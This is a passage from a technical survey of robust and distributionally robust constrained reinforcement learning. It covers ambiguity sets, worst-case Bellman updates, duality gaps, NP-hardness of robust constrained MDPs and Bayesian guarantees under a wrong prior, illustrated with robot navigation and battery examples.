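The dual also gives a quick bound on the margin. Suppose $u$ never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance. With $\lambda = L$, the penalty for moving probability is at least as large as any resulting increase in $u$, so the adversary can add at most $L\epsilon$ in one step and $\gamma L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole run. For $L = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound for the whole run is 0.089, so a radius that looks negligible for a single step can use up a budget of 0.05.

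### The distance between states

The same radius can give very different protection depending on the distance measure. The table compares ambiguity sets of radius 0.05 in the example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y P(y)\log\big(P(y)/\hat P(y)\big)$. Its radius is in different units from the others, so the table compares KL with them only on which states can gain probability.

| Ambiguity set | Worst distribution (clear, near, collision) | Worst-case cost |
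|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.010 |
| KL ball | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 0.021 |
| Wasserstein, "collision" 1 unit from "near" | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Wasserstein, "collision" 5 units from "near" | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Total variation | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.060 |

The KL ball contains no distribution that allows a collision. Since $\hat P(\text{collision}) = 0$, any such distribution would have an infinite ratio $P/\hat P$ there and be infinitely far from the estimate. Enlarging the radius therefore never raises the cost above 0.1, the cost of "near". Other sets that limit the ratio $P/\hat P$ also exclude collisions. Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome, as a Dirichlet prior does, would remove the zero, but the user would have to know in advance that a collision is possible.

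A Wasserstein ball can contain outcomes that never appeared in the log if they are close to outcomes that did. Neufeld and Sester consider this important when the estimate comes from historical data and future values need not repeat past ones. They add that a KL ball can be the better choice when the user is confident about which outcomes are possible. When only part of the next state is certain, they build that knowledge into the Wasserstein ball by making the transport cost infinite for any move that would change that part.

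Total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which all distinct states are one unit apart. The $L_1$ balls of earlier sections have this form, with twice the radius because they count both the probability removed and the probability added. They can also include distributions that put probability on unseen states, but they treat moving probability to a collision with a person nearby the same as moving it to a fall down a staircase in another building. The adversary therefore always moves probability to the highest-cost state in the whole environment.

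A sensible distance avoids this, but the user has to supply it. For navigation, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) suggest geodesic distance in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which is the length of the path the robot would have to travel. With straight-line distance, the two sides of a thin wall would be close together, and the adversary could easily move the robot through it. In the table, placing "collision" 5 units from "near" instead of 1 lowers the worst-case cost from 0.055 to 0.019, which is enough to bring the policy within a budget of 0.05.

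### Learning against the worst case

The robust Bellman update evaluates one policy. To find a policy with a good worst-case return, Neufeld and Sester modify Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. At each step, their version computes the best $\lambda$ from the reference distribution and uses the dual to correct the observed outcome. The estimates converge to the optimal worst-case values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink suitably.

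They tested it on a game in which an agent sees the number of heads among ten coins and may bet that the next throw will have more or fewer. The reference model assumes fair coins. A ball of radius 1 contains all throws of ten independent coins whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet for every probability they tested in this range, the ordinary policy earned more than the robust one. With fair coins, the ordinary policy made 35,082 over 100,000 rounds and the robust policy made 2,050. The robust policy did better outside the range. When the probability of heads was 0.2, it made 15,201 while the ordinary policy lost 18,438.

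The ball includes every distribution over the number of heads within the radius, and many of these couldn't come from ten independent coins, biased or not. The policy gives up reward to guard against them. In this game, the extra caution happened to help when the coins were more biased than the user had allowed for.

Large problems usually call for a parameterized policy, which an algorithm improves by following the gradient of the return. An ambiguity set makes this harder because changing the policy can also change which distribution is worst. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient of the worst-case return for problems with a fixed number of steps. If the worst distribution is unique and some stability conditions hold, the ordinary policy-gradient formula gives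 this gradient when that distribution is held fixed.

If several distributions tie for worst, the worst-case cost may have no gradient. Suppose that driving faster raises the expected cost at a rate of 0.3 under one of them and lowers it at a rate of 0.2 under another. The worst-case cost then goes up whether the robot speeds up or slows down. Hafsi and colleagues therefore compute a separate derivative for each direction of change. For finite problems, they give an algorithm whose steps never lower the worst-case return and whose limit points are policies that no small change can improve to first order, though these policies need not be the best overall. Their objective is the return alone. A constrained problem is harder because the worst distribution for cost usually differs from the worst one for return.

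### Perturbing recorded transitions

A robot's state often consists of continuous positions and speeds, so a planner can't list every possible next state. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) handle this case by altering next states recorded in one ordinary training environment. When the algorithm updates its cost estimates, a network replaces each recorded next state $\hat s'$ with a nearby one of higher predicted cost. A second network shifts the next states towards lower reward. Both changes are made only in the calculation, so the robot never experiences them.

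In their experiments the shifted next state is

$$s + (\hat s' - s)(1 + \delta_c),$$

where a neural network chooses the percentage change $\delta_c$ for each coordinate. If the robot moved 10 cm and $\delta_c$ is 0.02, the algorithm computes the cost as if it had moved 10.2 cm. A coordinate that did not change in the data cannot change in the shifted version either. The changes average about 2% over all stored transitions, so the network can use larger ones where they do more damage.

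Queeney and colleagues present a theorem that the worst shift, where a shift can be any function from next states to next states, gives exactly the worst case over the ball. The three-state example shows that this needs a qualification. There the adversary moves only half of the probability at "near", whereas a shift sends all of it to the same place. Moving all of it would use 0.1, twice the allowance, so no shift is allowed and the computed cost stays at 0.01 instead of 0.055. The same problem arises for a simulator with deterministic transitions, because a single shift can represent a small error that always happens but not a large error that happens rarely. The computed cost can also fall below the worst case because the learned network may not find the worst shift.

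The tests used five simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a budget of 100. The policies were trained in the ordinary environment, then run in environments with altered physical parameters. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard constrained learning.

| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
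| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary takes 10% of training actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary takes 5% of training actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Risk measure over a distribution of models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

The stronger adversary was about as safe as the perturbations but earned less reward, and it raised the training cost by disturbing the robot. The last method, which protects against the worst distribution over models, was significantly less safe than the perturbations and earned slightly more reward. This is expected from a less demanding form of robustness, although each method's result also depends on how much robustness the user asked for. The perturbations failed to keep the policy within budget in 13% of cases. These failures don't contradict the worst-case guarantee, because the altered environments were not chosen to lie inside the ambiguity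 set, but they do show that the guarantee offers little assurance about an arbitrary change.

### A ball around prediction errors

*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) also uses a Wasserstein ball, but one that contains distributions of temporal-difference (TD) errors rather than transition models. The agent learns to charge a battery quickly without exceeding a voltage limit, and a neural network predicts the total future violation for each action. The TD error is the difference between the network's prediction at a step and the sum of the violation observed at that step and the prediction for the next state. The ball contains all distributions close to that of the recorded TD errors, and its radius shrinks as the agent records more of them.

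The algorithm uses this ball to compute a safety margin $q$, then applies a limit of $3.6 - q$ volts instead of the real limit of 3.6. The margin is the mean TD error plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is just large enough that, under every distribution in the ball, the probability of an error outside the allowed range is at most 2%. As the predictions improve, $q$ shrinks and the agent can charge closer to the real limit.

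The first episode in each of ten 25-episode runs had no protection. Of the 240 exploratory episodes that followed, 3 exceeded the limit, while ordinary deep Q-learning with a penalty for violations exceeded it consistently. In a second test with a more detailed battery model and a 5% tolerance, 4.82% of time steps violated some constraint. The agent broke the temperature limit more often than ordinary deep Q-learning did because it learned to charge faster.

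Kandel and Moura acknowledge that TD errors are not exactly the model's errors, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to the real task. TD errors measure whether the network's predictions agree with each other on the recorded data. A network can be consistent there and still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried, and the margin would then be too small. The ball also doesn't protect against changes in the battery, because the errors come from data recorded before those changes.

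### What a mean and a variance guarantee

Kandel and Moura compute their multiple from recorded errors, whereas a moment-based ambiguity set gives one in closed form from only a mean and a variance. Let the uncertain cost $C$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the set contain every distribution with these two values. The user wants $C \le d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the set.

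Let $t = d - m$ be the room between the mean and the budget. For any $a \ge 0$, the event $C - m \ge t$ implies $(C - m + a)^2 \ge (t+a)^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C - m \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-m+a)^2\big]}{(t+a)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + a^2}{(t+a)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $a = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

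$$m + \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\sigma \;\le\; d.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$ the multiplier is $\sqrt{19} = 4.36$, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. No smaller multiplier works for every distribution in the set. The worst distribution puts probability 0.05 on a cost 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and probability 0.95 on a cost 0.23 standard deviations below it.

In the corridor, this worst case would be a collision probability of 0.102 with probability 5% and 0.026 otherwise, whereas the actual posterior has a single smooth peak. A user who is sure the distribution has only one peak can use a one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which lowers the multiplier to 2.81 and the corridor's bound from 0.102 to 0.076. The larger multiplier, however, also bounds the CVaR of every distribution in the set, so it limits the size of the worst costs as well as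 their probability.

The condition is easy to optimise when the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities. Suppose a policy for a one-step problem chooses each action with a probability listed in the vector $w$, and the actions' uncertain costs have mean vector $\bar c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The constraint becomes

$$w^\top \bar c + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w} \;\le\; d,$$

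which is convex in $w$, so standard solvers can handle it.

The mean and covariance are usually estimated from data, so they contain errors. Delage and Ye's moment-based set lets the mean lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around its estimate and puts an upper limit on the second moments around that estimate. If the mean may be off by 0.2 standard deviations and the second moment may be 1.2 times the estimated variance, the multiplier at $\delta = 0.05$ rises from 4.36 to 4.89.

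### Costs over many steps

The expected cost of a whole run is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. Its formula contains $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \cdots$, where the powers appear because the same uncertain probabilities apply at every step. The mean and covariance of the transition probabilities therefore don't determine the mean and variance of this expected cost.

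A bound based on a linear approximation of the expected cost can be unsafe. For the robot in the rubble, the probability of staying stuck has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. Near the mean, the expected cost of 16.8 rises by about 280 per unit of this probability, so the approximate standard deviation of the cost is 14. With the multiplier of 4.36, the approximate 95% bound is 78. But the posterior gives a probability of one half that the robot never gets free, in which case the cost is 100.

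One remedy is to apply the multiplier to the total cost itself. The user fixes a policy, draws models from the posterior and computes the cost in each, which gives the mean and standard deviation of $C_P(\pi)$ up to sampling error. The derivation above holds for any random cost, so the nonlinearity no longer matters. For the robot, the mean is 54.6 and the standard deviation is 45.4, which gives a bound of 253. The bound is correct but useless, since no model gives a cost above 100. Finding the best policy under this constraint is also no longer a convex problem.

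The user can also apply the multiplier one step at a time, inside the planning update, because the next step's expected cost $\gamma\,p^\top u$ is linear in the next-state probabilities $p$ once the future costs $u$ are fixed. As with the percentile update, the failure probability $\delta$ then has to be split across all the states. With 50 states and $\delta = 0.05$, each state gets 0.001, which raises the multiplier to 31.6, compared with 3.09 for a normal distribution.

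The reduction to a robust MDP avoids this multiplier but may also remove the protection. If the environment redraws the model at every step, only the mean model affects the expected cost. A moment-based set over models with a fixed mean then gives the same expected cost whatever its covariance, 16.8 for the robot. A Wasserstein ball over models helps only a little more. Grand-Clément shows that, for a ball around a sample of models, the adversary can shift each sampled model as long as the average size of the shifts is at most the radius, and that only the mean of the shifted models affects the expected cost. With a radius of 0.01 in the probability of staying stuck, the worst mean is 0.96 and the expected cost is 20.2. The bound is almost the same whether the sampled models agree or, as here, half of them leave the robot stuck forever.

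## Can a policy that satisfies its constraints in the worst case be computed?

The robust Bellman update gives the worst-case cost of one policy. A planner also wants the policy with the best return among those whose worst-case cost stays within the budget. This problem is the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP):

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) \le d.$$

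The worst model for cost need not be the worst for return, and with several constraints, each cost can have its own worst model.

### Checking a policy and finding one

Checking whether a given policy satisfies its constraints in the worst case is usually easy. If $\mathcal{U}$ is a short list of models, the planner computes the policy's cost under each one and takes the highest. For rectangular sets, the robust Bellman update gives the worst-case cost, and Grand-Clément shows that similar updates work even if the adversary chooses transition probabilities independently for each state but not for each action. For sets without such structure, even checking a policy is NP-hard.

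With a single constraint and a separate worst case for each state-action pair, finding some safe policy is easy too. The planner ignores the reward and uses robust dynamic programming to minimise the worst-case cost. If the minimum exceeds $d$, no policy is safe. Otherwise, the resulting policy is safe, but it may be useless, such as one that keeps a robot in its dock. The problem becomes difficult when the policy must also achieve a high return or meet several constraints.

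### Two worst cases at once

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit of battery for every step at work, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. At work it can stay or try to reach a charger, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 1. A step at the charger earns no reward and uses no battery, and the robot then returns to work. The budget for discounted battery use is 9.25, out of a possible 10.

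If the robot always tries to charge, its worst-case return is 5.26, in the model where every attempt succeeds. Its worst-case cost is 8.47, in the model where attempts rarely succeed. Each step at work adds 1 to both return and cost, so the return minus the cost is 0 in every model. But the worst-case return minus the worst-case cost is −3.21, because the two worst cases come from different models.

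Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain why the standard tools, dynamic programming and linear programming, fail on robust CMDPs. Dynamic programming finds the best action in each state separately, but under a cost constraint the best action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. Linear programming solves ordinary CMDPs because return and cost are both linear in the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. This approach fails in a robust problem because the same policy has different visit counts in different models.

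That leaves the Lagrangian approach, which gives cost a price $\lambda$ and maximises

$$L_\lambda(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) - d\Big).$$

In a CMDP, apart from the constant $\lambda d$, $L_\lambda$ is the return of an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. CMDPs also have strong duality, which means that if the planner maximises $L_\lambda$ for each $\lambda$ and takes the lowest of these maxima, the result equals the best return within the budget. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that strong duality can fail in an RCMDP, using a two-state problem with the same transitions as the charger example.

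A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. The best stationary policy here tries to charge 45% of the time, with a worst-case cost of exactly 9.25 and a worst-case return of 7.12. At a Lagrange multiplier of 3.1, always staying and always trying to charge both have a Lagrangian value of 7.67, compared with 7.12 for the best policy. At a lower multiplier the solver selects always staying, which breaks the budget, and at a higher one it selects always trying to charge, which has a return of 5.26. The solver does not select the 45% policy at any multiplier. If the success probability were known, all mixtures would have the same Lagrangian value at the right multiplier, and the gap of 0.56 would disappear.

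The robot can close the gap by choosing at random, at the start of each run, whether to charge. If it chooses with probability 0.49 to try to charge throughout the run, and otherwise never charges, its worst-case cost is 9.25 and its worst-case return is 7.67. The budget limits only the average cost, so about half of the runs can use the full 10 units.

In 2024, Zhang and coauthors obtained strong duality with policies of this kind, which pick one of a finite list of deterministic policies at the start of an episode and follow it throughout. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues object to a later step in the proof, which replaces the random choice with a single policy that uses averaged action probabilities. The two are not equivalent because return is not linear in the action probabilities. In the charger example, the averaged policy tries to charge 49% of the time and has a worst-case return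 of 6.93, compared with 7.67 for the original random choice.

### When the gradients cancel

Maximising $L_\lambda$ with a policy gradient can fail even with the right value of $\lambda$. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues built an example with two models, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and two actions. Policy $\pi_1$ always chooses the first action, and $\pi_2$ always chooses the second. For both policies, $P_1$ is the worst model for the objective and $P_2$ is the worst for the constraint.

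At $\pi_2$, slightly raising the probability of the first action improves the objective under $P_1$ and worsens the constraint under $P_2$. With $\lambda = 1$, these effects cancel, so the summed gradient is the same for both actions in every state. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, shifting probability between the actions has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian, and the algorithm stops at $\pi_2$ even though $\pi_1$ has a better Lagrangian value. A slight change to the example makes $\pi_2$ a strict local optimum, so small random perturbations don't help either.

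They prove that, for every discount factor, some problem has a trap of this kind with a loss of at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 18.6, in a problem where a total cost can be at most 100. The budget can be set so that the value of $\lambda$ in the example is optimal, so better tuning of $\lambda$ would not remove the trap.

### The epigraph form

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proposed to avoid the sum altogether. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case loss, meaning minus the worst-case return, and let $h(\pi)$ be the worst-case cost minus $d$. The best achievable loss is the smallest number $y$ for which

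$$\min_\pi \max\{f(\pi) - y,\; h(\pi)\} \le 0.$$

A policy that brings this maximum to 0 or below has a loss of at most $y$ and meets the budget. This is the epigraph form of the problem, and the algorithm solves it by bisection:

1. Take $y$ halfway between the lowest and highest losses still possible.
2. Search for the policy that minimises $\max\{f(\pi)-y, h(\pi)\}$. At each step, compute both terms and follow the gradient of the larger one.
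3. If the minimum is at most 0, lower the upper limit to $y$. Otherwise raise the lower limit to $y$, and repeat.

Ten rounds narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. Because the search in step 2 follows one gradient at a time, the two gradients can't cancel each other as they could if they were added together. The original paper claimed that this search has no bad local minima, and that the full method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of the budget after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. It presented this as the first such guarantee for RCMDPs.

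An erratum in the current version withdraws the claim. When $f(\pi)-y$ and $h(\pi)$ are equal, the search can get stuck if some average of their gradients leaves no direction of improvement. The proof assumed that, in that case, one of the gradients alone would also leave no direction of improvement. The erratum gives a counterexample with the numbers 1 and −1, whose average is 0 although neither is 0. The gradients can therefore still conflict wherever the two terms are equal, which they usually are at the solution because the best policy tends to use its whole budget.

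The bisection is still correct if another method solves step 2. If the search finds a policy with a maximum of at most 0, that policy is safe for every model in $\mathcal{U}$. But if the search gets stuck, the algorithm may reject a loss that some policy could achieve, and so return a worse policy or no safe one.

The error in the proof does not affect the experiments either. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested two settings, each with five constraints and ten random seeds. One had 7 states, 4 actions and five random models, and the other had 5 states, 3 actions and a KL ambiguity set. The epigraph method quickly found safe policies with low loss in both. The Lagrangian method failed to find a safe policy with the KL set, and a version that averaged past policies failed with the five models. These problems are small, and random models may not contain the traps that are possible in theory.

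### Why no quick repair is likely

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that descent can get stuck even without a constraint. In their example, a robot is in one of two rooms, and a different room is hazardous in each of the two models. Waiting in the safe room has no cost. Waiting in the hazardous room causes a collision, which has a cost of 1 and leaves the robot in the safe room. The other action, sheltering, takes the robot to the hazardous room or keeps it there, without harm.

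With $\gamma = 0.9$, always sheltering has a worst-case cost of 0.1, because one run in ten starts with a collision. Always waiting has a worst-case cost of 0.505, since the robot collides at most once and is safe afterwards. But a robot that waits 90% of the time and shelters 10% of the time keeps returning to the hazardous room and colliding, which raises its worst-case cost to 1.11. Any small change from always waiting increases the worst-case cost, so gradient descent stays close to that policy even though always sheltering is much better.

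A better algorithm could avoid this particular trap, but no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid every trap unless P = NP. The same paper proves that, even under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, where the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair, it is NP-hard to find a near-optimal stationary policy in an RCMDP, and also NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy meets all the constraints. The proof turns 3-SAT into an RCMDP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

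Each variable becomes a state where the policy chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a constraint with its own cost. The adversary picks the clause where the robot starts, and the robot then picks one of that clause's three variables. The cost stays within the budget only if the policy's choice at that variable satisfies the clause. For $\gamma = 0.9$, if the puzzle has a solution, some policy keeps every cost at or below 8.18. If it has no solution, every policy has a cost of at least 8.55 for some clause. Allowing a 4% violation would therefore not make the problem easy.

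The proof uses one constraint per clause, so it does not show that a problem with one or two constraints is hard. It also applies only to stationary policies. A robot that remembered its starting clause could set the same variable to true for one clause and false for another, and so meet every constraint in this construction.

The 2026 paper also corrects a result for robust MDPs without constraints. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) claimed that gradient descent finds near-optimal policies for general ambiguity sets. The 2024 paper pointed out an error in their proof and offered a corrected proof, but that proof has a different error. Before the 2026 paper, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructed a robust MDP with a suboptimal strict local minimum.

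Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that descent does find near-optimal policies if each policy has a unique worst transition model, or if one of the worst models gives the highest future cost for every state and action. Unconstrained problems with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets meet the second condition. However, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, so it is of little use for estimating actual running times.

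### What the other methods guarantee

In 2020, Russel and coauthors proposed one of the first Lagrangian methods for RCMDPs, which puts worst-case values into the standard policy-gradient formula. According to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, Wang and coauthors objected that this method ignores how the worst model changes with the policy, so the updates need not follow the gradient of the worst-case return. Wang and coauthors corrected this in 2022 with an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier. It converges to a point where the gradient gives no further improvement, but the charger and the two-model example show why the policy at such a point can be bad.

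Sun and coauthors (2024) use a trust region, which limits how much each update can change the policy. This keeps return and constraint satisfaction from getting worse under model uncertainty. An operator who already has a safe policy might value that more than a guarantee of near-optimality, but small steps can end in a local optimum.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) updates the policy without using Lagrange multipliers to weigh costs against return. If the current policy violates a worst-case constraint by more than a tolerance, the next update reduces the worst-case cost for that constraint. Otherwise, it raises the worst-case return. The paper claims convergence to an approximately optimal policy that meets the constraints within the tolerance, given accurate worst-case evaluations and some regularity conditions. If the ambiguity set is small enough, RRPO's convergence rate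 matches the best possible rate for ordinary CMDPs. In tests on a grid world and a car that must climb a hill, RRPO met the worst-case constraints, while its non-robust predecessor could violate them.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues list RRPO's setting among the NP-hard ones. Unless P = NP, no method can find near-optimal stationary policies in polynomial time for all RCMDPs with rectangular ambiguity sets and many constraints. This result does not refute RRPO's theorem, because the 3-SAT construction uses a large ambiguity set that lets the adversary send the robot to any clause. But it does show that the theorem's conditions on the set are essential.

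The table summarises these guarantees. Its entries for the first four methods are based on the account by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, who proposed a competing method.

| Method | Worst-case constraint | Return | Main condition or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russel and coauthors, 2020 | No guarantee | No guarantee | Heuristic updates |
| Wang and coauthors, 2022 | No guarantee for the final policy | Convergence to a stationary point | Only one type of ambiguity set |
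| Sun and coauthors, 2024 | Updates do not worsen it | Updates do not worsen it | No guarantee of near-optimality |
| Zhang and coauthors, 2024 | Claimed for an averaged policy | Claimed near-optimal | Averaging step is invalid in general |
| RRPO, 2025 | Met within a tolerance | Claimed near-optimal | Fast rate needs a small ambiguity set |

The second row uses the $R$-contamination ambiguity set, which Zhang and coauthors also assume. Each transition follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$, and with probability $R$ the adversary chooses the next state. As with total variation, the adversary can send the robot from any state to the worst state in the environment.

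If the uncertainty set is rectangular or a short list of models, an operator can check whether the final policy is safe by computing its worst-case cost directly, without relying on any of these convergence results. But without a guarantee of near-optimality, the operator cannot tell how much more return another safe policy could achieve.

### Policies that keep track of their budget

The guarantees above mostly concern policies that depend only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that this restriction can reduce return even when the ambiguity set is rectangular. Its example can be described using a robot that works at most two shifts, each of which earns 1 and uses 1 unit of battery. Expected battery use must not exceed 1. Chance determines whether the robot works the first shift, with a probability between 0.4 and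 0.6, and the robot chooses whether to work the second.

If the robot remembers whether it worked the first shift, it can work the second exactly when it did not work the first. It then always earns 1 and uses 1, whatever the true first-shift probability. Without memory, it must stay within budget even if that probability is 0.6, so it can work the second shift with a probability of at most 0.4. Its worst-case return is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which occurs when the first-shift probability is 0.4. If that probability were known to be 0.5, a robot without memory could also earn 1 on average, so the loss comes entirely from model uncertainty.

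Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration, adds the remaining budget to the state. It works backwards from the last step and solves a small linear programme for each combination of state and remaining budget. It learns the nominal model from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. For a total variation set and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of samples it needs is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

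$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With high probability, the policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return and exceeds the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. For 6 states, 2 actions, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression gives 120 million samples. Ganguly and Ghosh estimate that earlier policy-gradient methods would need at least $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. With a KL set, the bound also grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the rarest outcome is a collision with probability 0.001, this multiplies the bound by a million.

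The claim of near-optimality needs qualifying, because the algorithm requires the policy to respect the remaining budget in every state where it can, whereas the original constraint limits only the average cost over runs. Suppose the budget is 1, half of all runs start with an unavoidable cost of 1, and in every run the robot can then do a job that also costs 1. The job earns 10 in the runs that started with the unavoidable cost and 1 in the others. The best policy does the job only in the runs that started with that cost, and earns 5 on average. The algorithm's rule forbids the job in those runs, since no budget remains, and allows it only in the others, for an average of 0.5. This gap exists even when the model is known exactly. The rule can still suit an operator who does not want low-cost runs to offset high-cost ones.

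Tracking budgets also takes computation because it multiplies the number of states. With 200 levels of remaining budget, the factor is 200 for one constraint and 8 million for three. Ganguly and Ghosh tested their algorithm with a single constraint on a six-state version of RiverSwim, where swimming further earns more reward but also raises the constrained cost. The worst-case return started at about 0.24 and converged after about 50 iterations, and the policy met the constraint throughout. Two policy-gradient methods, one of them a robust version of RRPO's predecessor, reached the same return but took longer. In randomly generated problems with more states and actions, Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm met the constraint most of the time, and more reliably than the other two.

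## What does a Bayesian guarantee promise when the prior is wrong?

The posterior probability in a chance constraint over models depends on the log, the prior and the likelihood, which gives the probability of each log under each transition model. If the user chose the prior or the likelihood badly, a policy can satisfy the constraint at 95% and still be unsafe in much more than 5% of cases.

### What holds on average

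Suppose the true model really is a draw from the prior, and the log comes from that model. Let $q(\mathcal{D})$ be the posterior probability that the chosen policy $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ exceeds its budget. If the operator deploys only when $q(\mathcal{D}) \le \delta$, then

$$\Pr\big(C_{P^*}(\pi_{\mathcal{D}}) > d \,\big|\, \text{deployed}\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(\mathcal{D}) \,\big|\, \text{deployed}\big] \le \delta.$$

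A Bayesian guarantee is exact for any amount of data, but only as an average over the models that the prior could produce. For one fixed true model, the error rate can be higher.

In the corridor with 100 logged crossings, let the rule be to deploy if the posterior 95% quantile of the collision probability $p$ is at most 0.05. With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet prior is a Beta distribution. A Beta$(1,b)$ prior counts as one imaginary collision and $b$ imaginary safe crossings, and after $k$ real collisions

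$$\Pr(p > 0.05 \mid k) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(100+b,\, 0.05) \le k\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, 0.05)$ is the number of collisions in $n$ independent crossings that each have collision probability 0.05. An exact frequentist test has 100 in place of $100+b$, so the prior has the same effect as $b$ extra crossings without a collision. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), adds one such crossing and allows deployment after at most one collision. An optimistic Beta(1,49) prior, with mean 0.02, adds 49 and allows deployment after two. The table shows how often each rule deploys.

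| True collision probability | Uniform prior | Beta(1,49) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 68% |
| 0.04 | 8.7% | 23% |
| 0.051 | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.06 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The last three corridors are over budget. At $p = 0.051$, the rule with the optimistic prior deploys in 11% of logs, more than twice the 5% that a frequentist guarantee would allow. But the Bayesian guarantee holds easily if corridors follow the Beta(1,49) distribution. About 8% of corridors are then over budget, the rule deploys in 70% of cases, and only 0.6% of the deployed corridors are over budget. That last figure might matter to an operator with thousands of similar corridors, but an operator with only one cannot rely on such an average unless the prior describes that corridor well.

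Simulations can hide this difference. Petrik and Russell found that RSVF's guarantee was too high in 5% of cases, as intended, but they had drawn the true transition probabilities from the prior. Their test shows that the method uses its posterior efficiently, without showing what happens when the prior is wrong.

### When data outweigh the prior

The usual reason to expect a credible region to work as a confidence region is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, state it for a smooth model with finitely many parameters and a prior that puts positive mass around the true value $\theta^*$. As the number $n$ of independent observations grows,

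$$\sup_B \Big|\, \Pr(\theta \in B \mid \mathcal{D}) - N\big(\hat\theta_n,\, (n I_{\theta^*})^{-1}\big)(B) \Big| \to 0.$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and $I_{\theta^*}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior. Its centre and spread match those of a standard confidence region, so a 95% credible region has close to 95% coverage.

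For $n$ transitions from one state-action pair, the estimate is the vector $\hat p$ of observed frequencies, and the limiting covariance is $(\mathrm{diag}(p^*) - p^* p^{*\top})/n$. Lobo and colleagues point out that this matrix is degenerate, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The Dirichlet formula shows why the prior fades. If $A$ is the sum of the imaginary counts $\alpha_i$, the posterior mean differs from the observed frequency by

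$$\frac{\alpha_i - A\,\hat p_i}{n + A}.$$

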